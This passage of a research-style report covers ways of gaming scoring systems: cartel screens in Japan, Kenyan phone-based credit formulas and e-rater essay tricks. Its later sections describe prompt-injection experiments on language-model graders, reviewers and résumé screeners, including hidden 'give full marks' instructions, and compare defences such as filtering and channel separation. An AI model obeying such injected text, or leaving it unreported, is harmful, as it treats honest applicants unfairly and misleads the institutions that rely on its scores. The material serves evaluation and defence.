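In both versions, the firms that received letters clearly failed the test as a group beforehand and passed it afterwards, while the other firms kept failing. The versions differ in how strongly they support the conclusion that the letters were the cause. Because of the pairing and the discarded draws, the lottery had only 704 possible outcomes. Kawai and Nakabayashi calculated what the difference between the two groups would have been under each outcome, and the actual difference was more extreme than 95.2 per cent of the alternatives. The figure in the 2023 draft was 99 per cent, but that calculation compared test statistics, which also fall when there are fewer auctions to analyse. The later calculation is the better guide because it compares the price gaps themselves.

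Results on the companion test moved in the expected direction, but chance could explain the change. For the two tests together, 6.4 per cent of the possible draws gave a more extreme result than the real one. This is decent evidence that the letters changed how the firms bid, but 26 groups are too few to make it conclusive.

### Whether the firms had stopped colluding

Although the firms passed, they probably had not begun to compete. The best evidence is prices, which usually fall sharply when a cartel breaks down. Winning bids stayed at around 95 per cent of the reserve price and losing bids at around 97 per cent, with no sudden change when the letters arrived. The quality of the winning proposals didn't rise either. An experiment of this size could miss a small fall in prices, but probably not a general return to competition.

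Firms that had received letters also began to submit more losing bids above the reserve price, which cannot win. The increase was more extreme than in about 96 per cent of the possible draws. The average quality mark of losing bids also fell, but this reflects the same change, because the ministry gives a bid above the reserve price either the minimum mark of 100 or no mark.

The worked example shows how a cartel can use hopeless bids to avoid the test. The better firm can't lose by a wide margin with a valid bid, since even at the full 100 million yen it scores 1.500, within 0.7 per cent of the winner. If it bids 101 million, its quality mark drops to 100 and its score to 0.99, so the auction no longer has a narrow loser for the test to examine. The winner still gets the contract at 94 million. An honest firm can also overshoot a reserve price that it can't see, but a letter about bid-rigging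 gives it little reason to do so more often, unless the letter frightened it out of competing.

The weakest evidence comes from a test in the 2023 draft that the 2024 version leaves out. It compares how much work narrow winners and narrow losers had recently won. Cartel members often take turns winning, so a narrow winner in a cartel tends to have recently won less work than the firm it beat. Among the firms that received letters, the economists found this pattern both before and after the letters when they counted contracts from the previous 45, 60 or 90 days. They report no such pattern for 30, 120 or 150 days. The draft shows these results in plots and does not test whether the differences exceed chance.

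The firms probably kept colluding and hid it better, although Kawai and Nakabayashi acknowledged in 2023 that they couldn't completely rule out a breakdown of the cartels. In the draft, they advised authorities to be careful about sharing detailed evidence with firms that can easily hide collusion, while in the 2024 version they put more weight on using several screens together. A run of bids that can't win is a familiar sign of collusion, so a cartel that evades the price test this way can be flagged by another screen. To pass both, it would have to lower the winning bid, so the public would at least pay less.

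A stronger warning might have worked better. Kawai and Nakabayashi cite earlier studies of dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange and of banks that helped set the LIBOR interest rate. Both found that suspicious behaviour stopped soon after newspapers reported it. The Japanese firms faced no publicity and no sign of an official investigation.

### Paid challenges on Kenyan phones

Several Kenyan lenders decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. Around the time of the second experiment, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Borrowers have a reason to work out what the lenders' formulas reward. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a single day.

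The economists worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, from calls and texts to battery level. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners to install it. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid people for using their phones the way a certain kind of person would, such as a high earner. Sending more texts doesn't raise anyone's income, so nearly any change in phone use in response to these payments is gaming.

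Each Wednesday the participants could accept a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday, and they received their earnings by mobile money a day later. In some weeks the payment didn't depend on what they did, which gave the economists a record of normal behaviour. In other weeks the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate. One challenge offered 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings.

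These simple challenges measured how hard each feature is to fake. The economists assumed that each further change takes more effort than the last:

cost of changing a behaviour = ½ × c × (change)²

Someone who earns b cents for each action then does best by choosing

change = b ÷ c

so the response to a known payment reveals c. For texts sent, c was about 0.035, which means that a cent per text brings about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls c was 0.48, and a cent brings about two extra calls. It was about 6 for the number of different people who text the participant, where a cent adds a sixth of a person. Average call length hardly responded to payment at all.

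The individual figures are rough. A more direct estimate of the effect of a cent per text was 24.5 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. But the ordering is as one would expect, with cheap actions easier to fake than expensive ones, and actions under the participant's own control easier to fake than those that depend on other people. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

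### A formula that allows for gaming

An ordinary formula uses the weights that best fit people's normal behaviour. A manipulation-robust formula uses the weights that best fit the behaviour that people will switch to once those weights are in force. With a single feature, the two methods choose the base payment and the weight b to make these averages as small as possible:

ordinary: average of (truth − base − b × normal behaviour)²

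robust: average of (truth − base − b × (normal behaviour + b ÷ c))²

The extra b inside the second bracket is there because a bigger weight also provokes more gaming.

Gaming is hard to correct for because people differ in c. Some send five extra texts and others sixty, so a high count may come from someone who texts a lot anyway or from someone gaming the formula. If everyone had the same c, they would all send the same number of extra texts, and the formula could subtract them by lowering the base. The robust formula puts less weight on features that gaming muddles in this way, usually the ones that are easy to fake, but it doesn't have to drop them. Björkegren and colleagues simulated the more obvious policy of banning the most fakeable features, and found that it could also throw away useful information and leave too little to predict with.

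The ordinary formula for income started from a base of about $3, added 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The robust formula added 0.54 cents for each call but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It left out the total count of texts received and deducted 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, a number that was somewhat harder to fake.

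### What revealing the formulas did

The app introduced the full formulas between November 2019 and January 2020. It now offered users up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as having one of several characteristics, such as being a high earner, intelligent or married. Participants were randomly assigned the ordinary or the robust formula, and whether the app revealed it was also random. Those shown the formula saw it in plain words and could use a calculator with sliders to test different behaviours. The others knew only which characteristic the app was predicting.

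The economists measured accuracy by the typical gap, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it would have paid with accurate information about them. They used the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large gaps.

| Typical error, all characteristics together | Ordinary formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| On normal behaviour, with nothing to gain | $3.66 | $3.74 |
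| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula revealed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Formula revealed, as the cost model predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Revealing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23 per cent, while revealing the robust formula raised its error by 11 per cent. An institution that moved from a hidden ordinary formula to a revealed robust one would have seen error rise by 9.3 per cent, the figure Björkegren and colleagues emphasise. If there were no real difference between the two revealed formulas, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. For income alone, with fewer than a hundred participants on each side, the gap could easily be due to chance.

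Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's online appendix of August 2026 gives the same errors for the hidden and revealed formulas. An earlier version from July 2023, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put the two increases in error at 17 and 6 per cent, so the sizes have changed but the ranking is the same. The title has become more modest since *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), and "robust" is a fairer word than "manipulation-proof" for a formula whose error still rose by about a tenth.

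Secrecy protected the ordinary formula, mostly because people guessed badly. Only 38.5 per cent of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded when people couldn't see it, compared with 75.4 per cent when they could. But each challenge lasted a week, and the participants had little help and, unlike Xie and colleagues' simulated applicants, no chatbot to advise them.

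The phone data explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, which is a more serious weakness of the experiment than its sample size. A formula that weak has an error only about 1 per cent smaller than paying everyone the average. Nobody can game a flat payment, and a formula with smaller weights is closer to one. Some of the robust formula's advantage may therefore come from relying less on poor evidence, rather than from accounting for which evidence is easy to fake. A test on a score that predicted well before anyone gamed it would be more convincing.

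The choice of characteristics probably made the method look more effective too. Björkegren and colleagues preferred characteristics for which the ordinary and robust formulas differed enough to be worth comparing, and they note that this tends to select formulas that are more sensitive to gaming. This criterion wasn't in their published plan. Practice from the earlier challenges doesn't seem to explain the result. Among participants whom the app had never paid for the behaviours in a given formula, the errors after disclosure were $4.68 and $4.11, almost the same as before.

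The last row of the table shows that the cost model was rough. It predicted the robust formula's error well but greatly overstated the harm to the ordinary formula. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage manipulation, and that precise cost estimates may not be essential.

If so, an institution might be able to use much cheaper estimates. The economists asked 171 people, 13 of them experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations with revealed formulas, a formula built on the guesses still cut the error for income from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for one built on the measured costs. The guesses gave no benefit for intelligence. Regular retraining, the usual practice in industry, did less well. In simulations, it took about four rounds to approach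 the robust formula's accuracy and then became less accurate.

### What separates the two results

The Japanese screen was easy to evade because it relied on losing bids. A firm that intends to lose can bid almost any price, so in the terms of the Kenyan model, c was close to zero for the feature the screen examined. A cartel can't lower the winning price without giving up money. A screen built mainly on winning prices would therefore be harder to satisfy without competing, though the authority would need some idea of what a competitive price would be. Unlike the Kenyan formula, the Japanese screen wasn't designed around how much it would cost to change each feature.

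The participants also differed. The Japanese firms already had partners to coordinate with, a great deal to hide, and contracts with an average reserve price of about 128 million yen, or $1.3 million. The Kenyan participants acted alone for an average payment of about $4. That was close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, so the stakes were realistic for small lending, but they are a poor guide to a research grant or a college place. Gaming also grows with the prize in this model, so a funder couldn't copy weights from a ten-dollar trial. It would have to recalculate them for the larger prize and hope that the costs still held.

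The Japanese result poses a problem for fraud screens. An honest firm needs a detailed explanation to contest a flag, and the letters gave one, with plots and a list of auctions. But the same details show a dishonest firm what to change. Using several screens and explaining only the one that a firm failed would help, as long as the others detect the most likely ways of evading it.

The Kenyan method should carry over best to scorers that add up points for a few measurable features. Applying it to a language model that marks proposals would be much harder. The economists knew each participant's income from a survey before they fitted anything, whereas a funder may wait years to learn which projects were good. They could also pay people to change one feature at a time, but a language model has no list of features to work through. A funder could instead pay volunteers to raise their marks on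 a single criterion by any means they liked, then ask experts whether the proposals had improved. It would have to repeat this often, because polishing a proposal gets easier each time a better writing tool comes out. The Kenyan estimates of how hard each feature was to change had to hold only for the few months between the simple challenges and the full formulas.

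## Attempts to fool automated essay scorers, from 2001 to the present

The Kenyan economists tested which features were easy to fake by paying people to change their behaviour. Researchers who study essay scoring have mostly used a cheaper method, writing essays that deserve a bad mark and seeing what score the software gives them. Much of this work concerns e-rater, a scorer made by ETS, the American organisation behind the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. ETS has used e-rater on real GRE essays since 2008.

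### How e-rater turns an essay into a score

E-rater's score is a weighted sum of about a dozen features, and ETS fits the weights to the marks human readers gave thousands of earlier essays. Some features count errors in grammar, usage and punctuation. Others measure average word length, word rarity and sentence variety.

Two more features represent structure. The software divides the essay into units, such as a main point or the passage that supports it. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, define the features as

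organisation = log(number of units)

development = log(average words per unit)

Adding organisation and development gives the log of the number of words in the essay. E-rater therefore rewards length even though no feature on the list is called length. If a student pastes in a second copy of every paragraph, organisation rises by log 2, or about 0.69, and development stays the same.

E-rater predicts human marks well, although none of these features measures what the essay argues. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), a collection of ETS's own studies, reports that for essays that take a position on an issue, e-rater's scores correlated 0.79 with a human reader's, while two human readers' scores correlated 0.74 with each other. Adding two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same question raised e-rater's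 correlation with human scores to only 0.80, and ETS chose the version without them. The features work as proxies because people who write long, clean essays usually argue well too, but ETS measured that link on essays by people who were trying to write well.

### The 2001 challenge

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS invited people to write essays that e-rater would score higher than they deserved and others that it would score lower. The 27 participants, who included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own writing specialists, received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. They submitted 63 essays, which two trained readers marked from 1 to 6 without knowing what each writer was trying to do.

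The table compares the results with an earlier ETS study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students who weren't trying to trick anyone.

| Scores within one point of each other | Ordinary essays | Essays for the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater and human readers | 93% | 65% |

Raising the score was much easier than lowering it. Writers expected 30 of their essays to score too high, and 26 did, including 20 by at least a point and 8 by two or more. They expected 24 to score too low, but only 10 did, including 6 by at least a point. The half-point gaps mean little, since one arises whenever the two human readers differ by a point.

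The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Repeating a paragraph with a few words changed and the sentences reordered also worked well. Other writers rambled or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. The essays that e-rater undervalued had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions, according to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English. An honest applicant might write this way and get too low a score.

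These writers were experts with inside information, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often students would succeed. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if an important exam relied on it alone. ETS later programmed e-rater to flag repetitive essays and send them to human readers.

### BABEL and its nonsense essays

The writing researcher Les Perelman wanted to test whether only experts could fool automated scoring software. He and three colleagues built BABEL, a program that takes a few keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. One of its essays includes the question, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

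Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists e-rater's scores for 38 of these essays. Sixteen received the top score of 6, eighteen received a 5, and four received a 4. Sorting the essays by length shows that little else affected their scores.

| Length in words | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–858 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 896–998 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

Another essay received no mark because, at 1,071 words, it was over e-rater's length limit. All the essays were equally meaningless, so the quality of their arguments can't explain the pattern.

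The scores came from a practice website where e-rater is the only grader. In the real exam, a human would also have read each essay, so BABEL could not have earned a 6 there. But the website is a cheap way to find out what kind of writing gets high scores from e-rater, since it charges US$20 to score two essays, according to ETS's *ScoreItNow!™ Online Writing Practice Service for the GRE® General Test*. Perelman says ETS offered fuller access only if it could review any publication and remove references to itself.

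### The detector

Four years after BABEL appeared, ETS researchers published a way to detect its essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated more than 106,000 BABEL essays for 100 questions from three exams. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version, with new measures of grammar and coherence, cut many of the scores to 3 on three of the five writing tasks, which was still far higher than the essays deserved.

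The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish BABEL essays from real ones with similar e-rater scores. It made no mistakes when they tested it on 41,260 other essays.

The classifier used the same features that had given BABEL its high marks. BABEL's vocabulary was so rare that its values for word rarity didn't overlap with those of real essays. A weighted sum keeps adding credit as the number of rare words grows, but a classifier can learn that no student writes that way.

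False positives were also very rare. Cahill and colleagues ran the classifier on 434,656 real exam essays, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (Their abstract gives 76, but that counts only one of the tasks.) Human readers had given 89 of the 90 the lowest mark or no mark. In a major exam, a flag would only send the essay to a second human reader, so honest examinees would face little risk.

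The perfect result applies only to unedited output from one generator. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays mixing nonsense with sensible text would be harder to spot, but they doubt that such essays would fool e-rater as well.

The researchers also tried a more general check, which measures how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. On four of the five tasks, even the most coherent BABEL essays only matched the least coherent student essays. On the fifth, where students summarise two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably, so a cutoff strict enough to catch most of the nonsense essays would also have flagged many honest students.

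### Whether students learn milder versions of the tricks

Cahill and colleagues point out that students are unlikely to write like BABEL in an exam, but Perelman argues that they could be taught a milder version, such as adding long, empty sentences and pretentious words to their essays. Test-preparation firms would have an obvious reason to teach this if it worked.

The strongest evidence that test-takers may inflate their automated scores comes from mainland China. In 2009 and early 2010, e-rater gave 4,005 issue essays from test centres in mainland China an average of 3.41, while human readers gave them 2.96. For Taiwan, which shares the same language, e-rater's average was 2.73 and the human average was 2.76. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorise long passages of correct but generic prose. The gap was smaller for essays that evaluate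 a specific argument, where such passages are harder to fit in. *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on TOEFL Resources, a blog for teachers of an English exam, describes a later study of GRE essays in which human readers gave no extra credit for template text, but e-rater may have done.

The gap could also have arisen without any memorisation. The essays from mainland China were longer than average and had more language errors, rarer words and higher organisation scores. Expert readers who reviewed the largest disagreements thought that e-rater was too lenient about errors and gave too much credit for length. The ETS studies did not compare coached students with uncoached ones.

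### Altering real essays and scoring them again

ETS researchers have also developed a way to test a scorer for particular tricks. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines to Gaming*, patented the method. The tester scores a set of real essays, applies the same alteration to all of them and scores them again. The simplest measure of susceptibility is

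average score after the alteration − average score before

If the alteration can't have improved the essays, any increase in their scores shows that the scorer rewards gaming. Human readers don't need to mark the essays again, so the test can cover thousands of them before the scorer goes into use.

According to Cahill and colleagues, Bejar and colleagues altered GRE essays in 2014 by replacing up to 5 per cent of the words, chosen at random, with longer and rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the e-rater scores didn't change. That year, Higgins and Heilman tested three free programs that mark short answers. They made answers longer, added words from the question or inserted general academic vocabulary. Some of these changes had large effects, but the effects differed greatly between programs, and nobody could have predicted them from the design alone.

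A scorer may still be unsafe even if the average in such a test is low. Random substitution measures the effect on a typical essay, but a student with access to a practice website can try ten versions and keep the best. The test also covers only the tricks that somebody has thought of.

The evidence therefore supports only part of Perelman's claim. E-rater seems to score long, well-organised, generic prose too highly, and coaching may well have made such prose more common. Fancy words alone appear to help much less, and there is no good evidence that coaching firms teach anything close to BABEL's nonsense.

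### Essays written by AI

Without any coaching, language models can now produce the polish that e-rater rewards. Zhong and colleagues had ten models write 2,000 essays on two GRE questions, asking for about 500 words each. E-rater and professional GRE readers both scored the essays, and the readers did not know that AI had written any of them. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Average from human readers | Average from e-rater | Difference |
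|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave every model a higher average than the human readers did. The difference was largest for Llama 1, an early model that often wrote badly. E-rater gave 7 per cent of its essays a 2 or less, compared with 78 per cent for human readers. E-rater also made fewer distinctions among competent essays. It gave 98 per cent of GPT-4's essays a 5, while human readers split them almost evenly between 4 and 5. GPT-4o's average of 5.32 happens to equal the average for Perelman's 38 nonsense essays, although those were longer, answered other questions and were scored by an older version of e-rater.

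*AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026), a commentary from ETS, attributes the difference to how ETS trained e-rater. In essays by people, good grammar and clear organisation usually come with good reasoning. Language models produce text with few errors even when it has little substance, so e-rater scores it too highly using the same weights. Hao argues that AI has changed the assumptions behind e-rater and that e-rater itself isn't flawed. This is a fair account of the history, but an institution that uses the scores today has the same problem whether or not e-rater is flawed.

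With the better models, who wrote the essay may matter more than its inflated score. Human readers also judged most of these essays competent or strong, so a student who submitted one would do well whether a person or e-rater marked it. The newest models in the study date from mid-2024. Human readers would probably score essays from today's models higher, which would leave e-rater less room to overrate them.

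Hao recommends giving more weight to evidence and reasoning, and screening for AI text where the rules forbid it. Zhong and colleagues trained detectors on essays from a known model, and the best one for GPT-4o classified 98.8 per cent of essays correctly. They expect lower accuracy when people revise the text, and Hao says that detectors will need continual updating as new models appear. Hao notes that the problem mainly affects unsupervised writing, because supervised exams can exclude AI tools.

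### How much a human reader protects

The usual safeguard is to have a person read the essay as well. In the system Wendler and Bridgeman describe, one human marks each GRE essay, and e-rater's score is used only to check that mark. If the two scores differ by more than half a point, a second human reads the essay, and the final mark is the average of the two human marks.

ETS chose the checking system over a slightly more accurate method, averaging one human's mark with e-rater's, because averaging would have included part of e-rater's score inflation for mainland China in the final marks. It had compared several methods on 5,950 people who had taken the exam twice, using human marks from one sitting as the standard for the other. Averaging came within half a point of that standard 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for the checking system and 72.9 per cent for one human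 alone.

ETS expected 41 per cent of issue essays and 47 per cent of argument essays to need a second human reader, so its checking process would save only a little over a quarter of the readings needed if two people read every essay.

Pairing e-rater with a human reader also leaves a gap, because a student who games e-rater can still benefit from a human mistake. Suppose that an essay deserves a 3 and a trick raises its e-rater score to 4. If the human reader gives it a 3, the disagreement brings in a second reader and the trick gains nothing. If the first reader is too generous and gives it a 4, an e-rater score of 3 would have brought in a second reader, but the inflated score matches and the 4 stands.

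ETS may have changed the system since then. Its *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* mentions an e-rater score and software that looks for similar essays, but doesn't explain how ETS combines the human and e-rater marks. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* and Magoosh's *Who grades the GRE essays?*, both from test-preparation companies, say that ETS averages the two marks when they closely agree. If that means within half a point, the average could exceed the human mark by at most a quarter of a point.

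NCTE objects that humans and computers agree partly because testing companies train people to mark like computers. If so, a human reader would be a weaker safeguard than the agreement figures suggest. Even so, trained readers gave low marks to the repetitive essays in 2001 and to most of the essays Llama 1 wrote.

Some exams don't have a person read every essay. Texas planned to use an automated scorer in place of about 4,000 people who marked its state school tests, according to Applerouth's *AI Will Soon Be Reading Your College Admissions Essays*. Without a person reading each essay, a delay in fixing the scorer after someone finds a trick matters much more. ETS took four years to publish its answer to BABEL, and a scorer working alone would have kept rewarding BABEL's nonsense essays during that time.

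Cahill and colleagues describe this as a common pattern, in which somebody finds a trick and the developers block it. The patches can be very accurate, as the BABEL detector was, because honest students almost never paste the same paragraph five times or write pages of gibberish. But flagging length, polish and tidy organisation would hit honest students, because good essays have them too, so the scorer has to give these features less weight or measure the argument itself.

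## Tests of language models as graders and reviewers

Unlike e-rater, a language model can respond to what an essay argues, and on honest work it can mark about as well as a person. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh, 2026) tested 171 set-ups on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people also marked each student's exam. The best set-up was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, while the two human markers differed by 2.61.

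The institution's own wording could make the grading much less accurate. When Habibullah and colleagues added a short passage telling the model to be a strict grader, 14 of 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) were off by at least 8 marks on average, and three of them stopped grading altogether. The researchers traced the problem to two sentences about withholding credit. Further training on about 3,900 marked answers nearly removed it in five small models. Applicants can also try to influence the model with their own wording.

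### The Wharton grading study

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether a prompt injection could raise a paper's mark (*This is an Excellent Paper*, 2026). They used 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers from the archive SSRN. The rubric gave 0, 1 or 2 marks for each of five criteria: clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and writing quality. The researchers anchored the scores near the middle of the ten-point scale, which left room for increases.

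Each model graded each paper ten times unaltered and ten times in each of six versions containing an instruction to give full marks. The six versions covered every combination of two instruction lengths and three positions in the paper. The study included about 40,000 gradings.

| Model | Effect of the injected instructions on the score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Close to zero in almost all conditions |
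| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), two settings | Too small to matter in practice |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Over 10 percentage points on the longer papers in some conditions, and little or nothing in others |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI), an older and smaller model | Nearly 20 percentage points on average |

For the three frontier models (the most capable of their time), scores rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of ten. Wanjura and colleagues call this negligible for most grading. But the average would be the same whether every paper gained a quarter of a mark or one paper in ten gained 2.6 marks and the others gained nothing. The second case would matter much more to a funder that uses a score threshold, and the Gemini results are closer to that case.

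The frontier models mentioned the injected instruction in only 1.4 per cent of gradings. Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted injections best, mentioned it in 0.1 per cent. Ignoring an injection protects the score, but unless the model also reports it, the institution never learns of the attempt and the applicant can keep trying without penalty. Wanjura and colleagues suggest having another model check the transcripts when the stakes are high.

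The researchers wrote simple instructions and didn't refine them by trial and error, so a determined applicant could probably do better. These companies' leading models have also changed, and by December 2026 they included Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Later tests cover some of the models released in between.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two large AI conferences. Most of the models gave higher ratings than the human reviewers had, especially to weak papers, although GPT-5.4 was stricter than the humans at ICLR. The researchers then added a hidden instruction to the papers. Among papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, GPT-5.4 raised its score for 9.5 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash for about 76 per cent. Scores rose to 8 or more for 1.8 per cent of these papers with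 GPT-5.4 and 71 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash.

Some of GPT-5.4's small score increases may be ordinary variation, since a hosted model can give the same paper slightly different scores, but this variation can't explain Gemini's increases. The newest model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from May 2026, was about as easy to manipulate as Gemini 3 Flash, so an institution can't assume that a recent model resists manipulation.

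### ResumeShield and channel separation

An institution can also change how the applicant's text reaches the model. A careless screening system pastes everything in a résumé, including hidden text, straight after the employer's instructions. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compares two ways of changing this, one of which is to filter out the suspicious parts. Its filters keep only the text that would appear on the page, clean up disguised characters and delete phrases that address the screener instead of describing the candidate.

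Channel separation marks off the candidate's text instead of searching it. The program places the text between two markers, and the employer instructs the model to assess everything between them and never follow it as an instruction. The program also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so that a candidate can't end the block early.

Barach generated 104 artificial résumés, 72 of which contained an injection. Half of the injections used well-known wording, and half used paraphrases meant to get past the filters. An injection counted as successful if the screener obeyed it or the candidate's result clearly improved.

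| Defence | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting suspicious phrases only | 61.1% |
| Removing text that wouldn't appear on the page only | 33.3% |
| All filters together | 16.7% |
| Channel separation only | 0% |
| All filters and channel separation | 0% |

Barach used a simple program as the screener instead of a language model. The program always follows instructions outside the markers and never follows those inside them, so the zeros for separation were guaranteed. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to follow the markers only partly, but still expects separation to work better than filtering.

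A test with real models casts doubt on that ranking. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Automatic Grading Systems* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) used real student answers to 30 questions. Without a defence, the manipulated answers gained marks 57 per cent of the time on average. One defence added instructions to the grader's prompt, such as a statement that the student's answer was data and not a command. The other was PIGuard, a separate model that checks each answer for injections before it reaches the grader. The table shows the worst result for each grader across three kinds of manipulation.

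| Manipulated answers that still gained marks | With protective instructions | With PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 18% |

PIGuard, a filter, did better than the instructions for every grader and every kind of manipulation. The comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because Li, Filippov and colleagues assumed that the institution could recover the correct mark for any answer that PIGuard flagged. The instructions changed ordinary marks by less than 1 per cent, so an institution loses little by using both. Other filters may do much worse. A second filter caught 96 per cent of one familiar kind of manipulation but only 3 per cent of an unfamiliar kind.

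PIGuard's reported accuracy implies that it wrongly flags about 4 honest answers in 1,000. At that rate, if 1 per cent of submissions contained an injection and PIGuard caught 90 per cent of those, nearly a third of the submissions it flagged would be honest. Barach advises employers to send flagged résumés to a person rather than reject them automatically.

ResumeShield's own detector flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated résumés and none of the 32 clean ones. With so few clean résumés, the false positive rate could still be as high as 9 per cent. The four injections it missed were all paraphrased and visible. Barach argues that applicants risk being caught whether or not they hide the text, because software can detect hidden text whatever it says, and anyone who opens the résumé can see a visible attempt to cheat. But the risk of being seen deters applicants only if they expect a person to open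 the résumé.

Extracting only visible text is a nearly safe test, because honest candidates lose nothing when software ignores hidden text. ResumeShield can't yet do this for PDF or word-processor files, which are common formats for real résumés. Its artificial résumés also averaged only 462 characters, and Barach, the only author, wrote both the injections and the filters.

Separation and filtering do not stop a candidate from openly claiming five more years of experience than they have. The model is supposed to take that claim into account, so the employer has to check whether it is true.

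### Self-praise and confident claims

Text can raise a score without giving the model any command. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank groups of ten résumés for an IT support job. Some résumés included a line praising the candidate but adding no qualifications. When all ten candidates were equally qualified and only one résumé included the praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved it up 4.2 places on average, where rising from the average position to first would be 4.5 places. GPT-4o mini moved it up 0.6 places.

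With DeepSeek, the advantage of adding praise shrank as more candidates did it, and almost disappeared once about 80 per cent did. Some of that decline is inevitable, because the candidates can't all come first. In groups where half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five, praise raised a less experienced candidate by 3 places with DeepSeek and made almost no difference with GPT-4o mini. Praise therefore harms better candidates most when few candidates use it, which is also when an employer is least likely to be looking for it.

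*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 language models as graders of mathematics, where persuasive wording should be irrelevant. The models often gave wrong solutions higher marks when the solutions contained persuasive language.

The experiment most relevant to proposals tests the effect of confident wording. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each. Both versions were meant to keep the same evidence and claims, but the cautious one used many more hedges, such as "may" and "appears". Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it out of 10, and the researchers counted 4.5 or more as acceptance. The table shows the results for the three commercial models.

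| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident version scored higher | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Cautious version scored higher | 8% | 6% | 27% |
| Accepted only in the confident version | 5.6% | 21.0% | 15.1% |
| Accepted only in the cautious version | 1.0% | 2.8% | 10.1% |

All six models scored the confident version higher more often than they scored it lower, by ratios of 1.3 to 7. The cases where it scored lower help to separate the effect of style from chance. Gemini's scores for an unchanged paper varied a lot between reviews, and many of its changed decisions went against the confident version. Claude's scores were steadier, so most of its 21 per cent is probably due to the wording.

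The main effect is a penalty for unusually cautious writing, so making a paper sound more confident might help applicants less than the table suggests. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions clearly above the originals. Most of the originals were already written confidently. They had only 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones.

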